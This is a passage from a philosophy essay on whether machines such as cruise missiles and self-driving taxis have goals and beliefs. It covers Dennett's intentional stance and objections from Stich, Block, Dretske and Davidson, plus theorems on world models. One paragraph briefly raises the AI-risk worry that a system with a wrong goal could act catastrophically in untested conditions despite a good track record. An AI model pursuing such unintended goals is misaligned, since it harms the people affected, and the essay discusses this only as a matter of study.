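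Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, few people will feel sure that thought is involved. If many different clues trigger the movement, he added, the animal meets his condition anyway. This reply seems a little too strict about animals like the chameleon. It also implies that an engineer could make a missile more of an agent by adding a second sensor that didn't improve its performance. Bennett's condition is more convincing as a test of when we need to mention goals than of whether a thing has them.

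### Observers who can compute the physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a case to Dennett in which Martians find humans as simple as engineers find thermostats. The Martians can track every particle on Wall Street and predict days ahead which ink marks will appear as the closing Dow Jones average, without any idea that there are brokers or that anyone is buying anything.

1. If predictive power is the criterion, something is an agent only if treating it as one predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.
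2. The Martians predict human behaviour perfectly from physics, so treating humans as agents would not improve their predictions.
3. So humans are not agents from the Martians' point of view, although they are from their own.

This would mean that humans are agents only because of human ignorance. Similarly, a self-driving taxi would stop being an agent for any engineer who understood it well enough.

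Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict the exact motions of his finger on the telephone dial and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or a different broker could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Martians who don't realise this have missed the pattern. Dennett compares them to someone who studies an engine without realising that a different make of spark plug would work equally well.

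He also imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says "hello dear", asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, which includes the car braking at a junction five miles away to avoid hitting another vehicle. The human knew nothing about the junction, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

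When Dennett gave this example in Oxford, someone in the audience pointed out that the Martian could have predicted the human's prediction too, by computing what her brain would do. Dennett agreed, but he thought the Martian would see her words appear as if on a Ouija board, and would still be baffled that someone with so little information got the answer right. He also doubted that the Martians could do entirely without the intentional stance, since if they observe, theorise and communicate, they must at least regard themselves as having beliefs.

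In a later essay, *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett connected the reality of a pattern with the length of descriptions. Roughly, there is a pattern in some data if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anybody has found the shorter description. Suppose a taxi makes 300 trips to an airport and often has to avoid roadworks. A list of all its movements would fill volumes, but "It takes the quickest open road to the airport" fits in one line, and the exceptions might fit on a page. The Martians may prefer to use the full list, but by Dennett's standard the pattern is still real.

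This reply works for the taxi and the missile as well as for people. A gust of wind would have changed the missile's fin movements, but the missile would still have reached the depot. However, the reply also seems to work for the marble in the bowl, which reaches the same point by many different paths. To exclude the marble, Dennett needs to add that some patterns depend on what a system believes. He says that what people do next sometimes depends on whether they believe or want a particular thing, however much they differ in other ways. The missile has a crude equivalent, because the map somebody loads into it determines which way it turns, but the marble has nothing like this.

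The reply works only if an agent description doesn't have to predict better than every other description, since nothing can predict better than the Martians' perfect physics. The strong claim meets this condition because it requires only reliable prediction.

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a more realist alternative. He agrees that we should ask whether the intentional stance explains a system well, but he treats the answer as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett sometimes treats it as the definition. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having one isn't what makes them able to drive, and physicists have good evidence for gravity because assuming it explains so much. According to List, the evidence for agency is especially strong if treating a system as an agent is necessary to explain it adequately, and not just convenient.

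Humans pass this test easily. To explain elections without describing voters as agents, political scientists would have to treat them as physicists treat air molecules. List thinks that thermostats and chess computers both fail. His reason in the case of the chess computer is that we can describe it as a device that goes from each position on the board to exactly one next position. He concedes in a footnote that this may still involve describing it as an agent if we have to state the rule using the computer's own scoring of positions. That seems to be a real difficulty for him, because nobody could write out the next move for every possible chess position, so in practice the only usable form of the rule mentions what the computer is trying to maximise.

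List also says that if an AI system is too complex for other explanations to be practically feasible, we could treat it as we treat humans. What is feasible depends on who is explaining, so the Martian objection could be raised again, but it is much weaker against List than against Dennett. Two doctors may have different evidence about whether a bone is broken if only one of them has seen the X-ray, but that doesn't make the break a matter of opinion. Similarly, if the Martians can explain human behaviour without goals, they lack one kind of evidence that humans are agents, but that doesn't show that humans aren't agents.

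On List's test, the case for calling the missile an agent is weak, because its engineers can explain each course correction in terms of the route, the position estimate and the fins. The case for the taxi is less clear. List points out that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, for example why a self-driving car didn't stop at a junction when it could have. Printing the millions of numbers in its software wouldn't answer that, but "it had not detected the other car" might. But an engineer could give that answer from the design stance, so it doesn't show that we need the car's beliefs and desires to explain what it did.

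### Different goals that fit the same behaviour

A missile is flying north. Here are two explanations:

- It wants to reach the depot and believes that the depot is to the north.
- It wants to get away from the depot and believes that the depot is to the south.

Both explanations predict the same flight, and anyone can construct similar pairs for other behaviour. This leads to the following argument:

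1. If a system really has the goals that the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it, one interpretation must predict better than all the others.
2. For any behaviour, several combinations of goals and beliefs predict it equally well.
3. So predictive success can't determine which goals a system really has.

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann made a related argument by varying how good the agent is at getting what it wants. Someone who always makes excellent chess moves may want to win and be very good at it, or she may want to lose and be so bad at it that she always picks the move least likely to bring defeat. The mouse that ran from the cheese raised the same problem, since reversing the sign of its goal made no difference to its score. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because reversing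 both the goal and the skill adds very little complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs some assumptions about the agent that its behaviour can't supply.

Dennett's rules for ascribing beliefs exclude the second explanation of the missile's flight, that it is fleeing the depot but is wrong about where the depot is. The missile's stored map puts the depot to the north, so that is where the missile ought to believe it is. Any false belief needs a special explanation, and a missile that flees the depot would have a false belief on every flight. If somebody loads a map with the depot to the east, the missile will turn east, and we would have to suppose that it now thinks the depot is to the west. The missile's flight is consistent with this, but there's no reason to believe it.

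Further observation can settle some less contrived cases. Bennett discusses monkeys that give a warning cry when a leopard is near, and the others then climb trees. The calling monkey might want the others to climb, or to believe that a leopard is nearby. If it calls only when climbing is the useful response, the simpler goal of getting them to climb is enough to explain the calls. But if it also calls when every monkey in earshot is visibly in a tree already, and they might use the information in other ways, getting them to climb can't be the goal of all the calls. There is then a case for the more complicated goal of giving them a belief.

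Some ties between interpretations may remain whatever anyone observes. Dennett says that a tie can itself be an objective fact, since one real pattern doesn't exclude another. Bennett agrees that in such a case we shouldn't insist that the animal must believe one of the two things and we just can't find out which. McCarthy expected more observations to break most ties. Dennett likewise thinks that radically different but equally good interpretations are a negligible problem in practice for anything as complex as a human being.

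But more observations don't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player, because the reversed interpretation of her play fits a thousand games as well as it fits one. We exclude it by assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. That assumption is reasonable and already part of the intentional stance, but the stance then depends heavily on assuming rationality, even where people and machines don't behave rationally.

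### Mistakes in reasoning

The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that the assumption of rationality makes the intentional stance unfit to replace our ordinary talk of beliefs and desires:

1. The stance ascribes to a system the beliefs and desires that it ought to have, and predicts that it will act rationally on them.
2. An ideally rational system doesn't reason badly or overlook what follows from its beliefs.
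3. People do both, and we often explain their behaviour by saying so.
4. So the stance leaves out much of what our ordinary talk of beliefs and desires can explain.

Stich gives the example of an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his spacecraft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he saw an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither could be true of an ideally rational astronaut. Desires create the same problem. Smith knows that a bite of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys the bar and eats it anyway.

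Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. In one, the "hard line", Dennett plays down the problem by saying that we doubt a person's rationality only as a last resort, and that we then give up the intentional stance and treat the person as something that has gone wrong. Stich thinks this is false about what people do. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich concludes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

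Dennett also appeals to evolution, which he thinks has designed people to believe what they ought to believe. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, and these may be false. If an animal falls ill after eating one kind of food and then avoids everything that looks like it, it may acquire many false beliefs about what is poisonous. But where other food is plentiful, it will probably live longer than an animal that investigates each case.

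The "soft line" starts with an ideally rational system and then builds in limits on its memory and reasoning. Dennett had doubts about this, and compared it to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves per game. Later he was more willing to accept that we correct our rational predictions with what experience teaches us about people, provided that the predictions are still based on the assumption of rationality.

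Stich prefers the soft line, and the methods for measuring goal-directedness already do something similar by allowing for an agent that sometimes fails. This lets us apply the stance to an agent that makes mistakes, but it doesn't let us predict which mistakes the agent will make. A shopkeeper can predict that the boy will get 27 plus 15 wrong and 21 plus 15 right if he knows that the boy forgets to carry, but not if he knows only that the boy is right 80% of the time.

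In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett says that we do predict particular lapses, such as an opponent forgetting about a knight once we move the queen. Dennett thought that making such predictions rigorous would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance. Stich replies that psychologists who study errors of reasoning would then be unable to describe those errors in terms of beliefs. That may overstate the problem, since a psychologist could use beliefs to describe what people concluded and a mechanism to explain why.

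Machines make both kinds of error. The stance works for the cruise missile with the outdated map, because the missile acts sensibly on false information. But suppose a programming fault makes it add a correction where it should subtract one. It correctly registers that it is 200 metres west of its route, but although its goal is to get back, it steers further west. Someone relying on the stance would predict a turn to the east, and would get a better prediction from the programmer.

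Stich's own theory is that we understand others by comparing them with ourselves. When we ascribe a belief to someone, we say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert the same thing. Other people's mistakes bother us only when we can't imagine making them ourselves. His example is Otto, who has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, remembers the rule and is paying attention, but says it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would sooner suspect a hidden motive than believe him.

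If Stich is right, we should expect to have trouble ascribing beliefs to cars, because some of their mistakes are more like Otto's than like the boy's. A human driver can easily imagine not noticing a cyclist in the dark, but would find it much harder to imagine seeing barriers, a stationary digger and workers in bright jackets, and driving in among them. If a car did that after its software had correctly identified every object, it might be difficult to say what the car believed, even if taking the stance had let us predict everything else it did that day.

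### Conditions that nobody has observed

Suppose a self-driving car has met 10,000 pedestrians, all of them upright, and has braked whenever one stepped in front of it. "It wants to avoid hitting people" and "it brakes for things with the outline of a standing person" both predict this perfectly. But if a man is lying in the road, only the first description predicts that the car will brake.

1. The stance's record shows that it has predicted a system well in the conditions observed so far.
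2. That record supports predictions about very different conditions only if there is some reason to think that whatever produced the behaviour will go on producing it.
3. The stance doesn't supply such a reason, because it leaves open what mechanism produces the behaviour.
4. So the record alone doesn't justify predictions about very different conditions.

This matters in debates about the dangers of AI, where a common fear is that a system with the wrong goal will do something catastrophic that no such system has done before. If having a goal means only that ascribing the goal predicts the system's behaviour well, then years of good predictions about harmless behaviour are little evidence for or against the catastrophe. Someone who expects it needs other evidence, such as how the system works inside, what its training tends to produce, or how behaviour has changed from one generation of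 systems to the next.

A defender of the stance can reply that the criterion never had to be limited to past behaviour, and she can require the agent description to predict what the system would do in new conditions too. She will probably need to know a good deal about what causes the behaviour to find such a description. But that knowledge explains why the description will keep working, and she can still hold that being an agent consists in being predictable in this way. This seems to be a good reply, though it makes "the car is an agent" a stronger claim, because the claim now covers conditions that nobody has tested.

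The intentional stance can predict what people will do very well, even in new conditions. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it has ever happened, yet we can predict dozens of consequences. The president will meet the cabinet and relieve him of his duties, there will be investigations and a news conference, and newspapers will print editorials that readers will write letters about. No physicist could make these predictions in practice. They are safe because people have responded to many other surprises in ways that made sense given what they believed and wanted, so the stance has already been tested on people in many new conditions.

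The car's record is thinner in this respect, however many miles it has driven, because most were on streets the company had mapped and chosen. Dennett distinguishes two answers to why the intentional stance works on something. The easy answer is that evolution or an engineer designed it well, which he calls true but uninformative. The harder answer explains how the machinery works. He said in 1981 that nobody could yet give that answer for people. Engineers can give it for a thermostat, and anyone who knows the heat-seeking missile's rule can predict what it will do the first time it meets a flare. But in these cases people can predict the behaviour from the mechanism, without the stance. They need the stance more for a learned system such as the car's, but are less able to tell where the stance will stop working.

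### Which objections reach the modest claim

The lectern and Martian objections threaten only the strong claim. On the modest claim, the stance is worth taking where it improves somebody's predictions. It doesn't improve anyone's predictions about the lectern, and the modest claim allows that a better-informed observer might not need the stance. Bennett's condition also doesn't stop a pilot from thinking that the heat-seeking missile wants his engine if he has no time to think of anything better.

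Non-uniqueness doesn't undermine the modest claim either, as long as the rival interpretations predict the same behaviour. The cyclist can predict the taxi's right turn equally well by assuming that it wants to turn right or that it wants to avoid turning right but reliably fails. Non-uniqueness becomes a practical problem when the interpretations' predictions have matched so far but will differ later, as with the man lying in the road.

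Stich's objection and the objection from new conditions are relevant to the modest claim, because both describe situations in which the stance can predict badly. They don't refute it, because the claim is only that we should use the stance where it succeeds. But they give a pedestrian less reason to rely on what a car "wants" when the street looks unlike anything the car has probably encountered, or when the car has just made a mistake that no human driver would make.

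Defenders of the strong claim have to answer all five objections. They can answer most of them by amending the claim. But if they point to the taxi's inner states to explain why the stance will keep working in new conditions, they strengthen the realist's case that those states are the beliefs.

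## Representation and reasons as the criterion

A realist thinks that whether the taxi is an agent depends on what causes its behaviour. Two taxis might turn right at the fallen tree in the same way, but perhaps only one turned because something inside it represented the street as blocked. Ordinary descriptions of what people do already depend on causes like this. The philosopher Ned Block points out that the same motions might be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause.

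In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. On his view, two systems could behave alike in every situation, including ones that never arise, even though only one of them is intelligent.

The processing doesn't have to be human-like to count. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent. His argument therefore needs a case in which the processing clearly rules out intelligence.

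### A car that looks everything up

Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The machine would pass for a person. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes Block's verdict that the machine nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

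A taxi could work in the same way. Its computer would store a table with one row for every possible sequence of sensor readings since the start of the trip, and each row would contain one steering and braking command that a careful driver had chosen in advance. When a tree blocks the street, the computer looks up the matching row, and the taxi brakes and turns right. The taxi also avoids a cyclist, although nothing on board works out where she is going. She can predict the taxi from the intentional stance as well as she can predict any other taxi, so on Dennett's strong claim it has beliefs.

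Defenders of predictive power can reply that nobody could build this taxi. Suppose its sensors distinguish only 100 situations and report once a second. A two-minute drive then has 100¹²⁰, or 10²⁴⁰, possible sequences of sensor reports, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Similarly, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table for every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Any real taxi that drives this well must therefore be organised much more compactly, as Dennett said.

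Block answered that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible", as quoted in podcast notes on Podchaser. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim. His target was Alan Turing's test of machine thinking. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing by saying he claimed only that a machine that did well in the test would think in the actual world, where no such table exists. Dennett could likewise limit what he says about believers to the actual world, but he would then have to give up the claim that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer.

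The size of the table also doesn't help with simple machines, because a table with 100 rows could replace the heat-seeking missile's steering rule. The missile would fly in practically the same way, and it is hard to believe that only one version is an agent. So looking up an answer doesn't by itself seem to disqualify a machine. Block's machine probably troubles people because its table replaces so much thinking.

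McDermott goes further, arguing that even the enormous table might have a mind. Suppose scientists had a computer model of a human mind. Automatic rules for rewriting programs could, in principle, turn the model into a table of its responses, without anyone acting out the conversations. McDermott thinks we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original model, and that people overlook this because they focus on the trivial program that searches the table. A realist can reply that the thinking happened while the table was being filled. A chess player who repeats a line that someone else analysed isn't analysing it again. But if each step of the rewriting changes very little, the realist should be able to say roughly where the thinking stopped.

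Reliance on stored answers may also show in behaviour. McDermott notes that the table works only for conversations with a fixed time limit, and that judges who compared notes might expose it. The two-minute taxi would have no command for the 121st second. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simpler example: a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. New problems are therefore a good test of whether a system relies on stored answers, although the paper treats such tests as suggestive, not as proof. A defender of the stance can accept this too, since she already wants to test her predictions in new conditions.

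### A car with its driver elsewhere

Christopher Peacocke imagined a human-looking puppet that Martians control by radio so that it does whatever a person would do in its place. The puppet behaves as if it had beliefs, but it is only a body that receives commands. A taxi would be like the puppet if an operator in a distant office watched the camera pictures, saw the tree and turned the wheel. The cyclist could predict the taxi by supposing that it knows the street is blocked, but the operator, not the taxi, would know this.

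The defender can agree and say that the operator is the agent. If a colleague falsely tells her that the side street has closed, the taxi will stay where it is. If she goes to lunch, it will do nothing sensible. The cyclist was right that somebody's knowledge explained the turn, but mistook the operator's knowledge for the taxi's.

This answer seems right, but it relies on facts that the cyclist couldn't observe. The remotely driven taxi and the self-driving one look the same from the road, so to decide which of them contains the agent, someone has to find out where the commands come from. That is a small concession to the realist, because it means we can't tell from a body's visible behaviour alone whether *that body* is an agent. It leaves open what the source of the commands must be like to be an agent. If the operator turned out to be a computer in a data centre, we would have to ask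 the same questions about the computer.

### Dretske's condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more exact account of what the inside has to be like. On his view, an inner state can explain behaviour as a belief does only if it meets three conditions:

- It carries information about something, as a fuel gauge does about the fuel in the tank.
- It has the function of carrying that information, so that it misrepresents when it fails.
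- It steers behaviour because of what it indicates.

A state could carry information and move a steering wheel without moving it *because* of that information, which the last condition requires. Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

Parts of a taxi can meet some of these conditions without the others. The tread on its tyres carries information about how far the taxi has driven, and affects how it corners. But nobody designed the tread to record mileage, so a tyre that wears unusually fast doesn't misrepresent the distance. The passenger screen is designed to show what is nearby, so it would misrepresent the street if it showed a pedestrian who wasn't there. But if the screen only displays what the software has detected, unplugging it won't change how the car drives.

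The missile's stored map does better than either. Surveyors made its numbers match the heights of the ground, so it carries information. It also has the function of showing those heights, which is why the map that left out the waste heap was wrong and not just different from the terrain. And it steers the missile, since loading a different false map sends the missile off course in a different direction.

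It is harder to say whether the map steers the missile because of what it indicates. Engineers connected the map to the fins because they knew what the numbers stood for, but Dretske thought that this wasn't enough for the machine to have reasons of its own. On his account, an animal acquires reasons by learning. If a rat gets food when it responds to an inner state that indicates an open door, that state comes to control the rat's movements because it indicates an open door. Dretske thought that reflexes wired in by evolution didn't give an animal reasons either. The missile doesn't learn in this way, so its map meets only a looser version of the third condition than Dretske's.

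The taxi's forecast of a pedestrian's path is a stronger candidate. Suppose the software predicts that a woman standing at the kerb will step out in a second and a half. The forecast carries information if such predictions usually match what pedestrians do, and it is wrong if she is only waiting for a friend. Training made the software's forecasts more accurate and the car's responses to them safer. That looks much more like Dretske's rat, although engineers chose what to reward. Whether a purpose that comes from engineers can ever be the car's own is a question about original intentionality, which also arises for goals.

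An engineer can check whether the forecast controls the brakes by changing it to "will stay on the kerb" and rerunning the scene. She could check the forecast about the bus the same way.

The lookup taxi fails this criterion because no state in it stands for a pedestrian about to step out. Its place in the table does carry information, since the computer can reach a given row only after one particular sequence of readings. But each history that contains such a pedestrian has its own row, and changing one row affects only that history. In the ordinary taxi, one kind of forecast can influence the brakes, the steering and the choice of lane on thousands of streets. This reuse is probably a large part of why people are willing to say that the taxi *knows* about pedestrians.

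### Davidson's demand for reasons

Suppose a self-driving taxi stops at a crossing where the light is red and a man is walking across. Either would be a good reason to stop, and both predict the same behaviour. Davidson's causal theory offers a way to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he thought only causation could distinguish the reason someone acted on from the other reasons she had. To help find out what caused the taxi to stop, an engineer could remove the red light from its list of detected objects and see whether it still stops.

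But Davidson wouldn't have accepted that the car therefore had a reason. In his essay "Rational Animals" (1982), he asks far more of a belief than Dretske does. Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025) divides his argument into three steps:

1. Beliefs, desires and intentions can exist only in a network of other such attitudes.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
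3. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.

Davidson supports the first step with a story from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up at the oak. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree around, Davidson finds no sensible answer to whether the dog thinks the cat is in the oldest tree. He also doubts that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, since that would seem to require general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

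Similarly, a missile flying over the mine's waste heap registers that the ground is 68 metres high, but it has nothing that could count as believing that it is over a heap, or over something people dumped there. A taxi has a somewhat richer network. Its software connects "pedestrian" with a size, a range of speeds, several likely paths and a need to keep clear. It may still contain nothing about pedestrians having parents or being able to get cold. Davidson doesn't say how many beliefs are enough, so the first step alone doesn't settle whether the taxi has enough.

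Davidson supports the second step with the example of surprise. Someone who believes that she has a coin in her pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson argues that to be surprised, she must be aware of the contrast between what she believed and what turned out to be true, which requires the concept of a belief that can be false. He would presumably say that the missile's computer, when it corrects its position, registers a difference between two numbers without grasping that one of them was a mistake. Software that learns to give less weight to a faulty sensor comes a little closer to grasping this, but it still doesn't need a general idea of truth.

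The third step is the weakest, because Davidson admits that he has no direct argument that only language could provide the idea of objective truth. He compares the idea to triangulation. Two creatures react to the same object, and by talking about it they discover that each has a point of view and that the object is independent of both. Even if he is right that this requires language, a self-driving taxi that could discuss its route with a passenger might be harder to exclude than a missile. This applies only if the part that talked also controlled the driving, since a separate chatbot wouldn't give the steering software any reasons.

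One of Davidson's points doesn't depend on language. People often defend talk of animal beliefs by saying that we have no better way to explain what animals do. Davidson replies that this doesn't make the explanation true. His example is an observer who can explain a heat-seeking missile's movements only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified in saying so, but Davidson thinks the claim is false. The better explanation is that people with that desire designed the missile to move as it does.

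This is a good objection to anyone who infers beliefs directly from successful prediction. But the designers' desires don't explain everything the missile does, such as following a flare when they wanted it to hit the aircraft. To explain that, we need the rule the missile follows, and Davidson's observer would learn more from that rule than from facts about the designers.

The standard objection to Davidson is that babies and animals also lack language. Longin complains that Davidson's notion of agency doesn't fit what we want to say about children, or even about adults, because much of what adults do every day is automatic. A one-year-old who crawls round a sofa to get a ball has no concept of belief, but she is plainly trying to get the ball. Davidson can reply that her behaviour may be clever and flexible without being action for a reason. That reply is consistent, but it suggests that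 his account describes something narrower than the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Malcolm's dog has the goal of catching the cat, but it goes to the wrong tree because its information is false. For agency in this broader sense, something like Dretske's condition seems more reasonable.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Some researchers doubt that agents need inner representations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting without storing a picture of its surroundings. If he was right, a criterion that requires representation might exclude some very capable machines.

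*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can't happen for agents that are competent at enough goals. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to a given result. Under their theorem, anyone who can ask such an agent what it would do to achieve various goals can work out these probabilities from its answers, whatever is inside it.

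In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a delivery robot gets up an icy ramp on 70% of its attempts. We let it choose between two goals over 100 attempts, reaching the top at most *r* times or reaching it more than *r* times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the first move shows which one the robot has chosen. When *r* is small, a perfectly competent robot will choose "more than *r*". It will switch to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 70. We can therefore infer that its chance of success is about 0.7, even if we have never seen the ramp.

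Real agents aren't perfect, so the theorem allows for failures. Let *P* be the true probability, *n* the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Then

error in the estimate of *P* ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its world.

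The theorem also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must always be able to observe the current state and must never act at random. In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

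In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions by proving versions of the result for agents that act partly at random and for worlds they can observe only in part. He also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

We can learn very little about a missile from the theorem. It applies to agents that can pursue many goals with several steps, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which aims only at the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it always makes the best choice. A simple heat-seeking missile is close to such an agent. A cruise missile plans further ahead, but only for a narrow range of goals, and it can't return to an earlier state after it explodes.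 None of this shows that the missile lacks representations. It has a map because somebody loaded one, but we can't infer the map from the theorem.

The taxi is less narrow, but it may not qualify either, because roads change and a crash may be irreversible. The goals in the proof are also peculiar. For a taxi, they would include making the same turn 100 times and failing to find a gap in traffic at least 30 times. Waymo has no reason to train its cars for such goals, and a car that is excellent at carrying passengers could still be useless at achieving them.

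Even where the theorem applies, Richens and colleagues say it shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The policy is just the complete list of what the agent would do, so an impossibly large lookup table that handled all the goals would also contain a world model in this sense. The theorem therefore supports Dennett's claim that rich behaviour requires rich inner organisation, but the realist can't use it to distinguish Block's machine from one that thinks.

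### Rules that change themselves

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also look inside the system, but for change instead of representation. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and simply turns each input into an output. A Class II system remembers something about past inputs but always processes them by the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

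output now = rule now (input now) + noise
next rule = update (rule now, output now).

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though they don't think being in Class III is enough. Their examples are simulated electrical devices that receive the same alternating signal. A thermostatic switch responds instantly and identically every time. A memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past current or voltage, responds with a delay but settles into a fixed pattern. A memristor with an added adaptive mechanism keeps changing how strongly it responds.

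On this proposal the cruise missile is probably not an agent. It remembers its estimated position, but if its navigation rules stay the same throughout the flight, it is in Class II. The lookup taxi is also in Class II, because its table never changes. Waymo's taxi may be an agent if it uses a recurrent neural network, even though its learning ends before it reaches the road. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent networks in Class III. Such a network feeds its own earlier results back into later calculations, and once trained it can do so without further learning.

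However, the line between memory and a changing rule depends on how we describe the system. The update in the second equation is a fixed rule. If we count "rule now" as part of what the system remembers, a Class III system becomes a Class II system with a larger memory. The paper's examples show how hard such lines are to draw, since it puts on/off thermostats in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

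It is also doubtful that agency requires this kind of change. Suppose a drug stops a taxi driver's brain from adapting for ten minutes but leaves his memory and skills intact. If he spends those minutes driving an injured passenger to hospital, it would be strange to say that he isn't acting. The proposal may identify something agents usually need over a lifetime, but not what makes a particular piece of behaviour an action.

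### Reading the inside

A criterion based on inner states is useful only if researchers can find those states. A map that engineers loaded as a file is fairly easy to find, but in a trained network, the forecast of a pedestrian's path may be spread across thousands of unlabelled numbers. Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a second, usually smaller program trained to read some fact from the network's activity. If a probe can detect from the taxi's network activity that a pedestrian is about to step out, that is some evidence that the taxi represents this fact.

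But Richens and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether the information is in the network, the probe, or the two together. The camera pictures also contain the information, in a sense, and a sufficiently powerful probe could extract it from them. Researchers therefore change the state that the probe has found and check whether the behaviour changes to match. This is the engineer's experiment with the altered forecast, but in a learned network she may not know whether she has changed anything besides the forecast.

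The opposite danger is finding representations everywhere. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. Conant and Ashby's influential 1970 theorem supposedly showed that every good controller is a model of the system it controls. Richens and colleagues object that, under this theorem, a controller that does the same thing in every situation could count as a model. For example, a gate welded shut would then represent the traffic it blocks.

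Requiring the possibility of error excludes the gate, because it cannot be wrong about anything. It also makes disagreements about other machines easier to settle. Anyone who says that the taxi represents a closed road should be able to say which of its states does so, what would make that state false, and what the taxi would do differently if the state changed while the road stayed the same. An engineer with the cars' software and logs could then investigate the claim that they "thought the road was open" when they drove into the construction zone. The claim might turn out to be false even though it explained the accident well enough for everyone else.

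## Consciousness, life and the source of the machine's goals

Even if an engineer establishes that the missile's map represents the ground and that stored coordinates guide it to a fuel depot, somebody still typed those coordinates in. The navy wants the depot destroyed, and it is natural to say that the missile has no interest in the depot and only carries out the navy's wish. Anyone who says this rejects premise 4 of the argument for calling the missile and the car agents, namely that their goals are their own even if other people put them there.

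### Borrowed meaning

In philosophy, "intentionality" is the way one thing can be about another or directed at it, as a map is about a coastline and thirst is directed at water. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the philosopher John Searle compares three sentences. "I am thirsty" reports a real desire if the speaker has had nothing to drink all day. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, because lawns don't want anything. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" has that meaning only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls the thirsty person's intentionality intrinsic, and others call it original. The French sentence has derived intentionality, which it gets from the people who use it. The lawn has no intentionality, but behaves as if it did.

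On this account, the missile's map represents the ground as literally as a paper map represents California, but its intentionality is derived. "The missile wants to hit the depot" is like the remark about the lawn. Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that we find it natural to say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our purposes. He thinks nothing about doors follows from this way of talking, and says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing.

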